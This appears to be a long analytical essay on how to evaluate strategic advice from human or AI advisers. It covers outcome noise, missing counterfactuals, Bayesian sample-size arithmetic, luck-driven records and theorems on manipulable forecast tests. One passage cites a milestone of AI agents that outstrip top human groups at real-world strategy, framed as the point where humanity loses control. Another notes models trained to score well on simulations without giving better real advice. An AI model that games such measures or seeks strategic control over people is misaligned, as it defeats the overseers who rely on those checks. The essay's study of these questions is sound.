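# Evaluating long-range strategic advice when each decision has one noisy outcome and no counterfactual

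## What it means to check strategic advice

Strategic advice is about large commitments that are hard to reverse, such as entering a new market, joining an alliance or opening a second front in a war. Boards, ministers and generals have long taken such advice from other people, and can now also take it from language models. Either way, they want to know whether the adviser is any good. People can judge most advice by watching what happens next, but this works badly for strategy.

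Management scholars define strategic decisions as commitments of resources and courses of action that shape long-term performance. Allen and McDonald (2026), in *How Well Can AI Do Strategy?*, list five features that make these decisions unusually difficult: they have many interdependent parts, the stakes are high, the commitments run over several periods and can be only partly undone, feedback is late and noisy, and there are no clear precedents or rules to follow. The results also depend on what others do.

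### One decision, four obstacles

Suppose a European maker of kitchen appliances asks an adviser whether to enter the Brazilian market. The adviser says yes. The firm builds a factory and a sales network there, and five years later it has either made €50 million or lost €25 million. To keep the arithmetic easy, assume these are the only two possible results of entry. How much can the firm learn about its adviser from the one result it gets?

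A firm that expanded into Brazil on an adviser's recommendation, and sees the result five years later, has probably learned less about the advice than it thinks. The result includes noise, meaning variation that doesn't come from the quality of the decision. The Brazilian currency may have collapsed in year two, or a fire may have closed a rival's plant, and either event would have affected the result whether the advice was good or bad. The horizon, meaning the time between the decision and the outcome that counts, is five years, and the firm had to make many other decisions before it knew how this one had turned out. The firm also lacks the counterfactual, which is what would have happened had it chosen a different option, such as staying at home. Finally, the next decision will be different. If the firm now wants to know whether to buy a competitor in Poland, the Brazilian result is some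 evidence about the adviser, but it is hard to say how much.

These obstacles can't all be handled the same way. *9 kinds of hard to verify tasks*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares sorting tasks into "easy to verify" and "hard to verify" with sorting birds into ravens and non-ravens, which puts many different kinds of bird in one group. A client can reduce noise by looking at many similar decisions, and can deal with delay by waiting. But when results take years, an adviser finishes few cases in a career, and those cases may differ too much to combine. The missing counterfactual is a worse problem because neither waiting nor paying more will reveal what would have happened if the firm had decided differently.

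Some writers on war doubt that strategic skill exists. In *Is Strategy an Illusion?*, Betts answers ten critiques from sceptics who hold that the complexity and uncertainty of war make effective strategy impossible, but he still rates the prospects of carrying out any particular strategy successfully as weak at best. A fair check on strategic advisers therefore has to allow for the possibility that the best of them are hardly better than the rest.

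### Decision quality and outcome

Decision quality is how good a choice was given what could be known at the time. People tend to judge choices by their results instead, which psychologists call outcome bias.

Helzner (2026), in *Evaluating AI Decisions Under Uncertainty*, illustrates the difference between the quality of a decision and its outcome with an insurance example. A system must send each claim to ordinary handling or to a specialist. A claim that looks routine on all the available evidence may still become an expensive lawsuit, and one that the system mishandles may settle quietly. If the insurer later labels each decision "correct" or "incorrect" by how the claim ended, the labels reflect luck as well as the quality of the decision, and so does any test against those labels.

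Suppose that, on the evidence available at the time, entry gave the appliance maker a 60% chance of making €50 million and a 40% chance of losing €25 million. The expected value of entry was 0.6 × 50 − 0.4 × 25 = €20 million. If staying at home was worth €10 million on average and the firm could bear the risk, "enter" was sound advice, but it would still lose money four times in ten. If the evidence had supported only a 40% chance of success, the expected value would have been 0.4 × 50 − 0.6 × 25 = €5 million, and the firm should have stayed at home. Recommending entry would then have been a mistake, although the client would have had a 40% chance of making €50 million.

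Helzner suggests checking a decision's procedure as well as its results, by asking whether the decision-maker combined the options, the uncertain consequences and its own preferences in line with a stated standard. One such standard is subjective expected utility, under which the decision-maker weights the value of each consequence by its probability, adds up the results for each option and picks the option with the highest total. This check doesn't require an outcome, so delay and noise don't affect it. It would catch an adviser who puts success at 60%, accepts the figures above and recommends staying at home, but not one who says 60% where the evidence supports 40%, because that adviser is consistent but wrong about Brazil. Helzner presents the procedural check as a supplement to accuracy, which seems right, since someone still has to find out whether the probabilities are accurate.

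### The missing counterfactual

Holland (1986) gave the standard statement of the counterfactual problem in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, building on work by the statistician Donald Rubin. In our example, the unit *u* is the firm, the treatment *t* is entering Brazil, and the control *c* is staying at home. The firm has two potential outcomes, *Y*ₜ(*u*) if it enters and *Y*꜀(*u*) if it stays, and the effect of entering is the difference, *Y*ₜ(*u*) − *Y*꜀(*u*). But the firm does only one of the two, so nobody can observe both outcomes or the difference between them. Holland called this the fundamental problem of causal inference. His example is a fourth grader who spends a year on a new arithmetic programme. The test at the end gives one score, but there is no score for the same child after the same year on the ordinary programme.

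Here are four ways the firm's situation could really be, in millions of euros:

| Situation | Result if the firm enters | Result if it stays at home | Effect of entering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain, and home would have been worse | +50 | +10 | +40 |
| Gain, but home would have been better | +50 | +80 | −30 |
| Loss, and home would have been better | −25 | +10 | −35 |
| Loss, but home would have been worse | −25 | −60 | +35 |

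A firm that enters Brazil sees the result of entering but not what would have happened if it had stayed out. If it made €50 million, it cannot tell whether the advice left it €40 million better off or €30 million worse off than staying out would have. It might, for example, have made more by spending the same money on its home factories. A firm that lost €25 million may still have had excellent advice, because a rival left alone in Brazil might have used its profits there to undercut the firm at home and cause it a larger loss.

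Holland also argues that the effect of a cause is always relative to some other cause. We can't say whether the firm was right to enter the market until we name the alternative. It could have stayed at home, licensed its brand to a local manufacturer or waited two years, and each of these has its own outcome that we never observe.

Causal knowledge is still possible, and Holland describes two ways round the problem. One, which he calls the scientific solution, is to assume that things stay the same. Someone who flicks a light switch and sees the lamp come on is confident that the switch did it, because the room was dark a moment before and would have stayed dark. This assumes that it doesn't matter when one tries "off", and that having tried "off" doesn't change what "on" will do afterwards. Neither assumption holds for market entry. Brazil will be a different market in five years' time,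 and building a factory there and then closing it changes the firm.

The statistical solution estimates an average effect across firms instead of the effect on a single firm. Some firms enter a market and others don't, and the difference between the two groups' average results estimates the average effect of entering. But firms don't enter Brazil at random. Those that enter are mostly the ones that expected to do well there, so the difference may partly reflect which firms chose to enter. Even a perfect estimate would tell the client only whether entry is profitable for firms in general, and the client hired an adviser to learn whether it is profitable for their own firm. Testing the adviser would require varying the advice.

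### Domains with a verifier

Many other tasks have an outcome-based verifier, a check that grades an answer by a result in the world or in a computer. *LLM's Verification Problem* (2026) gives the usual examples. A proof assistant such as Lean checks mathematical proofs by computer, unit tests run software to check that it does what it should, and the rules of chess determine who has won. The counterfactual causes little trouble here. A proof's validity doesn't depend on what other proofs might have looked like, and anyone who wonders about a different chess move can set up the position again and play it.

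AI has advanced most where such checks exist. Allen and McDonald recount that AI systems surpassed human experts at chess, Go and the video game StarCraft II years ago. AI systems have written code on their own since 2025, and by 2026 they were settling century-old mathematical conjectures every week, according to the newsletter Philosophical Multicore.

Jason Wei (2025), in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, argues that the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how easy the task is to verify. He names five properties that matter: everyone agrees on what a good solution is, a check takes seconds, many checks can run at once, the check tracks quality with little noise, and it can rank solutions as well as pass or fail them. Entering Brazil does poorly on nearly all of these. A check takes five years, the firm can run only one, and the result depends heavily on luck.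 People may not even agree on what a good result is, because the chief executive may want market share while the shareholders want dividends. Wei's example of a claim that is easy to make and slow to check is a new diet, which would take years to test. A diet is still easier to check than entering Brazil, because researchers can give it to a thousand people.

Andrej Karpathy makes a similar argument about practice in *Verifiability*. An AI system can practise a task if it can start over, make many attempts with little effort and get an automatic reward for each. He puts strategic tasks among those that lag because they don't meet these conditions. This argument is about training and doesn't show that AI is bad at strategy. Karpathy allows that a system trained on other tasks may become good at unverifiable ones through generalisation, but the client still has to find out whether it has.

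Gooen (2025), in *6 (Potential) Misconceptions about AI Intellectuals*, questions whether strategy is so hard to check. He points out that AI has also improved at the parts of programming that no test covers, such as elegance and ease of maintenance. He proposes assessing strategic skill through forecasting questions, strategy-heavy games such as Civilization 5, and predictions of what particular experts would say about a strategic question after deliberation. He adds lighter checks, such as whether an argument is consistent and its facts are right. He also notes that human intellectuals face the same problem with speculative questions. These methods are reasonable and do give evidence, but they all test something other than advice on a real commitment. Their value therefore depends on external validity, the degree to which results from a test setting hold in the real one. An adviser could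 forecast Brazilian inflation very well and still misjudge how a Brazilian rival will respond to a new factory.

### What a claim of superhuman competence asserts

The idea of strategically superhuman AI as a milestone comes from the LessWrong user benwr. In *Not all capabilities will be created equal*, which Gooen cited as recent in February 2025, benwr asked at what point humanity would have lost control to AI agents, and found the usual milestones, such as artificial general intelligence, too vague about which abilities matter. The post proposes watching for AI agents that can outdo even the most capable human groups at acting strategically in the real world. The relevant skills are those of world-class chief executives, military officers and statesmen: predicting people and groups, persuading them and building coalitions, and making robust plans over years. When asked whether this milestone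 was just as vague as the others, benwr said yes and hoped to make it more precise.

Part of the vagueness comes from measuring action rather than advice. When a reader imagined a small agent on a laptop, benwr replied that it would count as strategically superhuman only if it also had the resources to rival the most capable human groups. That condition makes sense for a warning about loss of control, but it mixes skill with money and power. Skill at giving advice is easier to isolate, because the same client with the same budget can put a question to two advisers. An adviser has superhuman strategic competence if it gives better strategic advice than the best human individuals or teams across the range of cases claimed. Three parts of this definition need to be specified before anyone can test an adviser against it.

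A test of strategic advice has to specify whom the AI must beat. According to METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, Google DeepMind's scale of AI levels reserves "Superhuman" for systems that outperform 100% of skilled humans. Benwr's post sets a higher bar, the best human groups, since a good team may beat every one of its members. Readers of the post noticed that these groups will get better if human strategists start working with AI, so an AI might never overtake them however capable it becomes. Benwr was content to let the bar rise in this way, so a claim that an AI has passed it needs a date and has to say which tools the humans had. A more awkward problem is that nobody has a reliable list of the best human strategists. Chess ratings rest on thousands of games, but a celebrated chief executive makes only a handful of big decisions. Like the appliance maker's decision, each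 has a noisy outcome and no record of what the alternative would have produced, so the human standard is about as uncertain as the AI ability it is meant to measure.

The claim also needs a margin. "Better" could mean €1 million more per market entry on average, or €30 million. When results vary between +€50 million and −€25 million, the smaller edge would take far more cases to detect.

Whether an adviser is better than humans can also depend on the kind of case. An adviser might beat the best humans on average because it does better in hundreds of ordinary market entries, yet do worse than they do in a debt crisis or a war, when the client needs it most. A narrower claim, such as one about consumer-goods firms entering middle-income countries, is more likely to be both true and testable than a claim about "strategy" in general, which covers all of these cases.

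### What certification requires

Certifying an adviser means giving evidence strong enough that a careful decision-maker could rely on the claimed competence in new cases. For the claim about Brazil and similar cases, the AI and the best available humans would have to advise on the same cases with the same information, and on enough cases to outweigh luck. Graders would have to score the advice by its value to the client, including the value of the options the client turned down, and not by how persuasive it sounded. The test cases would also have to resemble future ones closely enough for the results to apply to them.

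AI advisers add a difficulty because they change over time. Allen and McDonald warn that findings about GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, two early OpenAI models, may not hold for later ones. With a five-year horizon, a verdict on today's model would arrive long after its developer had replaced it. The verdict would apply to the newer model only if there were reason to think that skill carries over between versions.

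Csaszar, Lee and colleagues (2026) argue in *Can AI Do Strategy?* that it is rational for organisations to delegate decisions to AI when it has a track record against an accepted way of scoring performance. In algorithmic trading, for example, decisions moved to machines fairly quickly once the machines did measurably better. The authors grant that in strategy feedback is slower, causes are harder to pin down and the objective is less clear. They place market entry in the top tier of their scheme, along with mergers and changes of business model, where an AI would be acting as a chief executive. Since the outcomes take years, they want benchmarks, simulations and audits that give credible evidence of decision quality sooner. They also warn of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. A developer who trains a model to score well on a market-entry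 simulation may end up with a model that does well in the simulation but doesn't give better advice about real markets.

An adviser whom nobody has certified in this sense may still be worth listening to. Boards often hire such consultants, and a firm can sensibly use an AI's analysis of Brazil if it checks the facts and makes the decision itself. The firm needs much stronger evidence if it plans to overrule its best people whenever the AI disagrees with them.

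## How much an outcome says about the decision behind it

The appliance maker's result in Brazil is weak evidence about its adviser, as a simplified example shows. The example sets aside the missing counterfactual and assumes that everyone agrees on whether a decision succeeded. It also assumes only two kinds of adviser: good ones, whose decisions succeed 60% of the time, and ordinary ones, whose decisions succeed 50% of the time. With a gain of €50 million or a loss of €25 million at stake, a good adviser is worth 0.1 × €75 million = €7.5 million more per decision than an ordinary one.

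### What one success is worth

Bayes' rule gives the probability of a hypothesis once new evidence has come in. If the firm starts out 50% confident that its adviser is good, then after one success

P(good | success) = (0.5 × 0.6) / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.5) ≈ 0.545.

Five years of waiting have moved the firm from 50% to 54.5%. A failure would have moved it to 44.4%.

Seeing ten decisions instead of one hardly helps. Each success multiplies the odds that the adviser is good by 0.6/0.5 = 1.2, and each failure multiplies them by 0.4/0.5 = 0.8. A good adviser's typical record of six successes and four failures multiplies the odds by 1.2⁶ × 0.8⁴ ≈ 1.22. The firm should then be 55% confident that the adviser is good, about as confident as after one success.

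*Underdogs and One-hit Wonders* (Denrell, Liu and Maslach, 2022) points out that how much a success reveals about ability depends on the ratio between the success rates of good and poor performers, not the gap between them. In its example, 50% of high-quality agents succeed but only 5% of low-quality ones do, so a single success raises the probability that an agent is high-quality from 50% to 91%. Even a ten-point gap can be informative if the task is hard enough. If good advisers succeed 15% of the time and ordinary ones 5%, one success raises the firm's belief that its adviser is good from 50% to 75%. Advisers can exploit this. *Why Genius Leads to Adversity* (Katok and Siemsen, 2011) argues that research and development professionals have an incentive to choose solutions that aren't the most likely to succeed, because difficulty changes what an outcome signals about ability.

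A board that has to hire one of two people can reasonably act on evidence as weak as 54.5%. *Selecting the Best* (Drugov, Meyer and Möller, 2026) proves that even when noise is much larger than the differences in ability, an organisation that wants the more able of two candidates should favour the one who did better early on.

### How many decisions it takes

Suppose the firm wants a test that an ordinary adviser would pass only 5% of the time and a good one would pass 80% of the time. Over *n* independent decisions, an ordinary adviser's success rate varies around 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.5/√*n*. A good adviser's rate varies around 0.6 with a standard deviation of √(0.6 × 0.4)/√*n*, or about 0.49/√*n*. The pass mark has to sit 1.645 standard deviations above 0.5, to keep out 95% of ordinary advisers, and 0.842 standard deviations below 0.6, to let in 80% of good ones. These two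 distances have to add up to the gap of 0.1:

(1.645 × 0.5 + 0.842 × 0.49) / √*n* = 0.1

This gives √*n* ≈ 12.35 and *n* ≈ 153, with a pass mark of 87 successes. A firm that made three such decisions a year would need 51 years to make that many decisions.

That calculation is the easier one because it assumes the firm already knows that ordinary advisers succeed 50% of the time. If the firm has to estimate both success rates from separate records, for example those of an AI and the firm's best human adviser, the same standard requires about 305 decisions from each.

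### Shared shocks

The figure of 153 also assumes that the decisions are independent, which they usually aren't. If the firm enters Brazil, Argentina and Chile on the same advice and a recession hits South America, all three entries may fail together, and the firm learns much less about the advice than it would from three independent failures.

Let each outcome have variance σ² and let every pair of outcomes have correlation *r*. The average of *n* outcomes then has variance σ²(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)/*n*. The average of *m* independent outcomes has variance σ²/*m*. Setting the two equal shows how many independent decisions the record is worth:

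*m* = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

As *n* grows, *m* approaches 1/*r* but never exceeds it. Even at *r* = 0.05, 153 decisions are equivalent to only about 18 independent ones, and no record can be equivalent to more than 20. At that correlation, a good adviser with an endless record would pass the 5% test only about 22% of the time. A record could be equivalent to 153 independent decisions only if the correlation were below 0.0065.

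This ceiling depends on every pair of decisions sharing the same shocks. A firm can do better by collecting cases from unrelated industries and decades, or by comparing each result with those of rivals in the same market, which removes the shocks they all shared. Clustering also does little harm when there are many clusters. *Evaluating Skills, Not Just Agents* (2026) measured how much AI agents improve when they receive "skills", which are packages of written instructions, and warns against treating its 947 comparisons as independent. But when the researchers resampled whole skills instead of single comparisons, the average improvement still came out between 0.19 and 0.235 on their scale. A firm may have far fewer clusters than the study's 64 skills, since its record may include only two recessions.

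### The best record out of many

Clients usually look for an adviser with an impressive record, but someone in a large enough crowd will have one even if nobody has skill. The chance of ten heads in a row is 1 in 2¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024, so if 1,024 people each flip a coin ten times, we should expect one of them, on average, to get ten heads. The chance that at least one does is about 63%. Gardner's *What we can learn from Paul the octopus* applies this to the octopus famous for predicting World Cup football matches. The chance of calling eight matches correctly by coin flip is 1 in 256, and millions of people had made predictions.

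The firm can still apply Bayes' rule to the winner if it starts from a realistic base rate. Suppose that ten of the 1,024 advisers are good and the rest are ordinary. A good adviser has a 0.6% chance of ten straight successes, six times that of an ordinary one. But there are so many more ordinary advisers that we should expect 0.99 perfect records from them and only 0.06 from the good ones. An adviser with a perfect record therefore has about a 6% chance of being good, which is much higher than the 1% the firm started with but still far too low to rely on.

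The usual remedy is to select on one set of results and test on another. In *What Does Skill Lift Actually Measure?* (2026), for example, researchers examined cases in which AI agents had succeeded at least 80% of the time without added instructions. Adding instructions seemed to cut the success rate by 16.1 percentage points, but on held-back trials the drop was 0.5 points, with a margin of error that included zero. Many of the cases had qualified partly because of luck in the first trials. Real skill persists in the second set of results. About 70% of the "superforecasters" in one forecasting project kept that rank the next year, according to Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2016). But a strategic adviser may need another twenty years to produce a second set of results.

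### Records that hide a rare disaster

Suppose an adviser tells the appliance maker to buy all its compressors from one cheap supplier. This saves €1 million in 99% of years. In the other 1% the supplier fails, production stops, and the firm loses €200 million. The expected result is 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 200 = −€1.01 million a year, so it is bad advice. Yet the firm has about a 60% chance (0.99⁵⁰) of going fifty years without a failure.

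For those fifty years the record shows a steady gain with no variation, so any test based on the average and spread of past results would rate it highly. A safe strategy that earns €1 million every year with no hidden risk is certain to produce fifty clean years, and the dangerous one has a 60% chance of doing so. Fifty clean years therefore raise a 50% belief that the strategy is safe to only 62%. The firm would need about 300 clean years before it could reject a 1% annual risk at the 5% level.

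Collecting more data of the same kind is very unlikely to reveal this problem, but asking what happens if the supplier goes bankrupt may reveal it in an afternoon.

### When the best results point away from skill

Denrell and Liu (2012) showed in *Top performers are not the most impressive when extreme performance indicates unreliability* that people with the very best results can be less skilled on average than people with slightly worse ones. In one of their simulations, as described by the health news site The Doctor Will See You Now, five million players each played 50 rounds. Each player had a skill level and a "dependency", meaning how strongly success or failure in one round raised the chance of the same result in the next. The most skilled players tended to have about 40 successes, and average skill was lower among players with more.

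The reason is easier to see in an extreme case. Suppose 1,000 good advisers each make ten decisions, which succeed independently 60% of the time. Another 1,000 advisers are ordinary. Their first decision succeeds half the time, and its result settles the other nine, because an early win brings money and better clients and an early loss drives both away. About six of the good advisers and 500 of the ordinary ones will have ten successes. About 336 good advisers will have seven or eight, and no ordinary ones will. A client who knew all this would prefer an adviser with seven successes to one with ten.

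The order of results can matter for the same reason. In one of Denrell, Liu and Maslach's scenarios, a first success raises the later success rate of high-quality agents from 60% to 70%, and that of low-quality agents from 40% to 59.5%. Because these rates are closer together, a second success raises the probability of high quality only from 60% to 64%. It would have raised it to 69% if the first success had left the rates unchanged. If high-quality agents succeed 50% of the time after a first failure and low-quality agents only 5%, a failure followed by a success gives an 87% probability of high quality, compared with 64% for two successes. Denrell and colleagues find a similar pattern in an experiment on music downloads. Among songs that ended with the same market share, those that started out unpopular were better than those that started out popular.

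A weak adviser can also rank first by taking more risk. Suppose a careful adviser's decisions earn €10 million on average with a standard deviation of €5 million, and a reckless one's earn nothing on average with a standard deviation of €30 million. If results follow a bell curve, the reckless adviser has about a 9% chance of earning more than €40 million on a decision, while the careful one's chance is about one in a billion. Liu and Tsay (2023), in *A normative theory of luck*, trace this idea to a 1991 model by the organisation theorist James March, in which the competitor with the most variable results is likely to win against very many others, whatever its average.

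The reversal doesn't always occur. If everyone's results contain the same bell-shaped noise and nothing reinforces early luck, a higher result always means higher expected skill. *Inequalities, chance and success in sport competitions* (2019) simulated sports tournaments and found that winners needed both high talent and a lot of luck. A simulation also can't show that its mechanism is the one that produces real outcomes. Econlib (2018) raised this objection to a different model, which used luck to reproduce the actual distribution of wealth, because other causes could produce the same distribution.

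The evidence from real data is mixed. Liu and Tsay analyzed 8,297 acts in the US Billboard 100 music chart from 1980 to 2008. Acts that reached the top 20 could expect their next single to reach only between 40 and 45, while acts that had peaked between 22 and 30 had the best prospects. That is a real reversal, but word of mouth is unusually strong in the pop charts. Oikofuge's *Keuschnigg et al.: The Plateauing of Cognitive Ability Among Top Earners* describes a weaker pattern in Swedish data on men's earnings and their scores on a military cognitive test. Average ability rises with earnings up to about €60,000 a year, then levels off, with a slight dip at the very top. Cognitive ability is only one part of what makes people good at their jobs. For strategic advisers, a plateau at the top seems more likely than a sharp reversal, but even a plateau is enough to make the most spectacular record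 a poor guide to who is best.

### Calling the rare event

Advisers often become famous for one bold prediction, such as a crash that nobody else foresaw. Denrell and Fang (2010), in *Predicting the Next Big Thing*, argue that getting such a prediction right can be a sign of poor judgment. Extreme outcomes are rare, so forecasters who consider all the evidence seldom predict them. Forecasters who overreact to a single signal predict them often and are sometimes right.

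Suppose a market collapses in 5% of years. A careful forecaster predicts 20% of collapses and raises a false alarm in 1% of normal years. A crank bases each year's forecast on a coin flip and so predicts 50% of collapses. If careful forecasters and cranks are equally common, someone who predicted a given collapse has a 71% chance of being a crank. Yet cranks are wrong in 50% of all years, compared with about 5% for careful forecasters.

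Denrell and Fang supported their model with two laboratory experiments and with professional forecasts of interest rates and inflation from the *Wall Street Journal*. In *“Experts” Who Beat the Odds Are Probably Just Lucky*, Denrell (2013) recounts that the analyst with the most correct extreme forecasts (six) had the worst overall record, missing by 41.5% on average, against 17.4% for the others. Another forecaster, Sung Won Sohn, correctly predicted high inflation after visiting a jeans maker that couldn't keep up with demand for its $250 jeans. He had ranked 43rd and 49th out of 55 in the two previous periods.

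These cases are striking, but each involves a single forecaster. A trader writing on the blog Daily Speculations objected that the data run only from mid-2002 to mid-2005 and that the measure of accuracy was unfamiliar. Denrell says that successful bold predictions don't signal competence at all, which is a stronger claim than the model supports, because what they signal depends on how often the forecaster makes them. Two correct bold predictions are better evidence of competence from someone who has made only two in a career than from someone who makes ten a year.

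Accuracy also differs from value to the client, because a count of right and wrong calls leaves out how much each mistake costs. If missing a collapse costs 200 times as much as a needless precaution, the client loses less by listening to the crank in the example than to the careful forecaster, who misses four collapses in five. Taking the precaution every year would cost even less.

### Ways to need fewer decisions

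All of this may look too pessimistic, because 60% against 50% is a small gap. An adviser who was superhuman in any dramatic sense would presumably do far better, and the number of decisions needed falls roughly with the square of the gap. With the same 5% and 80% standards, the formula gives:

| Success rates to tell apart | Independent decisions needed |
|---|---|
| 55% and 50% | 617 |
| 60% and 50% | 153 |
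| 70% and 50% | 37 |
| 80% and 50% | about 15 |

Sport has gaps of this size. *The Relative Importance of Ability, Luck and Motivation in Team Sports* (2021) studied English premiership rugby, where each team plays 22 games a season. Luck accounts for 0.0114 of the 0.0380 variance in teams' win rates, or about 30%. If half the teams had a 60% chance of winning each game and half had a 50% chance, each team would have to play about 230 games for luck's share to fall to 30%.

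Even a large difference can take more than a few trials to detect. *Not All Skills Help* (2026) calculated how often its test would detect a 0.30 change in an AI agent's performance from a single skill. The test would detect it 38.5% of the time with 12 randomised trials, 80% with 30 and 98% with 50.

Gaps in skill among top strategists are also likely to be small. Liu and De Rond (2016), in *Good Night, and Good Luck*, explain that each round of promotion removes weak managers, so those who reach the top differ little in skill while luck varies as much as before. Studies of how much chief executives affect their firms' profits have to look for differences among people selected in this way. Competition narrows the gaps further. In an example from the same review, 100 firms choose simultaneously among three product markets with 100, 30 and 10 consumers, and the firms in each market share its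 demand equally. If all the firms reason well, they spread out so that each market offers the same expected profit, and the firms that do best are those whose market happened to attract fewer rivals than expected.

An AI could avoid the first of these limits, because nobody picked it from the same pool, but luck would still affect its results. *Exploring limits to prediction in complex social systems* (2016) quantifies luck as the share of variation in success that remains once skill is known. The larger that share, the less accurate even a perfect predictor can be. Suppose luck prevents any adviser from succeeding in more than 65% of market entries, and the best humans already succeed in 60%. Even the best possible AI would then have an advantage of only five percentage points over them, and detecting it would take about 583 independent decisions, which could take one firm centuries to make.

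Another reply is that firms see how much they made, not just whether they succeeded. If outcomes follow a bell curve, recording the amounts reduces the number of decisions needed from 153 to about 97. It doesn't help in the Brazilian example, because there are only two possible amounts, and each one shows only whether entry succeeded. When a few huge results dominate, using amounts can make matters worse. The single-supplier strategy's yearly results have a standard deviation of €20 million, so detecting a €1 million difference in the average would take about 2,500 years. *Do Venture Capitalists Beat Random Allocation?* (2026) describes the same difficulty in start-up investing, where a few investments produce most of the returns and the best investors could reach very high returns by chance alone.

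A firm could also score intermediate results. The trading blogger whirligigbear, in *Are You Good or Just Up?*, recommends this to people who bet on events and would run out of patience waiting for enough final outcomes. If a trader keeps buying at 10 cents and the price keeps moving to 11 cents within an hour, the trader is probably seeing something others miss. The appliance maker could, for example, count how many Brazilian shops stock its products after six months.

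This is the most useful of the three replies because it shortens the horizon as well as adding data, but it adds less data than it seems to. Ten quarterly sales figures from the same factory are strongly correlated, and if the correlation between them is 0.5, they carry less information than two independent results. They also need some link to the final outcome. In games with known rules, an analyst can calculate how much a move changed the chance of winning and subtract the luck of the dice. Nobody has a way to calculate this for Brazil, where good early sales may mean that customers like the product or that the firm is selling it too cheaply. An adviser whose reputation depends on early sales will also be tempted to recommend low prices.

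## Formal results on testing an adviser whose rejected advice is never tried

More decisions reduce the effect of luck, but they don't show what would have happened under the options not chosen. Economists and computer scientists have proved theorems about what a client could learn from an endless record. Some are discouraging, and most of the encouraging ones require either a second adviser for comparison or a client willing to try options that look worse.

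### How an ignorant forecaster can pass a test

Forecasts are easier to test than strategic advice when the client's actions don't affect the outcome. Suppose an adviser gives the probability each quarter that the Brazilian currency will fall. The appliance maker's factory has no effect on the currency, so every forecast can eventually be compared with what happened. An obvious test is to compare the average forecast with the share of quarters in which the currency fell.

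*Manipulability of Future-Independent Tests* (Olszewski and Sandroni, 2008) shows how someone who knows nothing about currencies can pass. The forecaster keeps a running total of forecasts minus falls, and forecasts a 50% chance of a fall when the total is zero, 100% when it is negative and 0% when it is positive. If the currency falls in the first quarter, the total is 0.5 − 1 = −0.5, so the next forecast is 100%. Another fall leaves the total at −0.5, and a quarter without one moves it to +0.5. The total always stays within 0.5 of zero, so after 100 quarters the average forecast is within half a percentage point of the actual frequency of falls, whatever the currency did.

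A stricter test is calibration, which requires the currency to fall in about 70% of the quarters to which the adviser gave a 70% chance, and likewise for every other probability. Foster and Vohra's *Asymptotic Calibration* proves that a forecaster who may randomise can pass this test too, against any sequence of events. Forecasters of very different skill can also be equally calibrated. Foster and Hart's *Calibeating* (2023) gives the example of a place where it rains every second day. One forecaster says 100% and 0% on alternate days and is always right, while another says 50% every day, yet both are perfectly calibrated. The paper therefore recommends testing expertise with the Brier score, the average squared gap between forecast and result, which is 0 for the first forecaster and 0.25 for the second. But a score of 0.25 is poor when the rain is predictable and the best anyone can do when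 it is a coin flip, so the client can't tell from the score alone whether the forecaster knows anything.

Alvaro Sandroni proved in 2003 that an uninformed forecaster can pass any test that reaches its verdict in finite time and never fails a true expert. Olszewski and Sandroni's theorem covers every test with two properties: the verdict depends only on the forecasts and events so far, and an expert who reports the true probabilities passes with probability at least 1 − ε, whatever those probabilities are. A forecaster who knows the test but nothing else can pass it with a probability as close to 1 − ε as they like. If true experts pass 95% of the time, for example, this forecaster can pass almost 95% of the time.

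The proof treats the test as a game between the forecaster and Nature, which picks the events. A forecaster who knew the probabilities Nature was going to use could announce them and pass with probability 1 − ε, because the test has to pass anyone who reports the truth. The minimax theorem, a basic result about games in which one side's gain is the other's loss, then implies that some way of randomising the forecasts does almost as well without that knowledge, against every sequence Nature could pick. Because the test has to pass true experts, a forecaster who knows nothing about the events can pass it too.

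This holds only if the forecaster knows the test, or at least the odds with which the tester will choose among several. It can also fail if the tester demands a complete theory at the outset, including forecasts for histories that may never happen, such as the chance of a fall after two quarters of rising inflation. In *A nonmanipulable test*, Olszewski and Sandroni (2009) constructed a test of this kind that an ignorant forecaster can't count on passing. Stewart showed that testing also becomes possible if the tester has prior beliefs about how the events arise and lets true experts fail with a small probability under those beliefs. Most advisers, however, give one forecast at a time, and Shmaya proved that every test of such forecasts in a very broad mathematical class can be manipulated.

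### Comparing two forecasters

Comparing two advisers avoids the problem. Al-Najjar and Weinstein proved in *Comparative Testing of Experts* (2008) that if one of two experts knows the true probabilities, a simple test can identify which one, to any desired precision and within a fixed finite time. Each event counts in favour of whoever gave it the higher probability. If one adviser gives the currency an 80% chance of falling every quarter, the other says 50%, and it falls in eight quarters out of ten, the record is (0.8⁸ × 0.2²) / 0.5¹⁰ ≈ 6.9 times as likely under the first adviser's forecasts. An impostor's forecasts can look acceptable on their own, but they can't do as well on this test as those of someone who knows the true probabilities unless the two sets of forecasts are nearly the same, in which case the client loses little by listening to the impostor.

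A test that compares two advisers suits a claim of superhuman competence, because that claim compares the AI with humans. But the test requires both advisers to forecast events that the client will see. If an AI recommends entering Brazil and the firm's best strategist recommends staying at home, the firm will see the result of only one of those choices.

### A decision-maker and an adviser

Babichenko (2026), in *Testing Decision Makers without Counterfactuals*, asks whether comparison still works in that situation. In every period, a decision-maker and an adviser each choose one of *n* actions. The decision-maker's action produces a result *u*, and nobody sees what the adviser's action would have produced unless both chose the same one. Babichenko's example is a government and an opposition, but the model also fits a board and its adviser. One of the two parties knows everything the other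 knows, plus something that leads to better choices on average. An outside observer wants to identify this better-informed party, and each party cares only about being the one the observer picks.

Babichenko studies scoring tests, in which the observer scores every period and averages the scores. In one such test, results are rescaled to lie between 1 and some maximum *K*, and a period with result *u* scores *u* if the board and the adviser chose the same action and −*u*/(*n* − 1) if they chose different ones. An average of zero or more counts for the board, and a negative average counts for the adviser. The board therefore tries to match the adviser's action while the adviser tries to avoid a match, with stakes that depend on the action the board takes.

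It is hard to see at first why such a rule would reveal anything about knowledge. Take two actions, A and B, and suppose both parties know that A yields 9 and B yields 1. The scores are:

| | Adviser names A | Adviser names B |
|---|---|---|
| Board takes A | +9 | −9 |
| Board takes B | −1 | +1 |

If the board always took A, the adviser would always name B, and the board would score −9 every time. The board can protect itself only by taking A 10% of the time. Its average score is then 0.1 × 9 − 0.9 × 1 = 0 if the adviser names A, and −0.1 × 9 + 0.9 × 1 = 0 if the adviser names B. In general, the board has to take each action with a probability inversely proportional to that action's expected result, so it has to know the expected results to get the proportions right.

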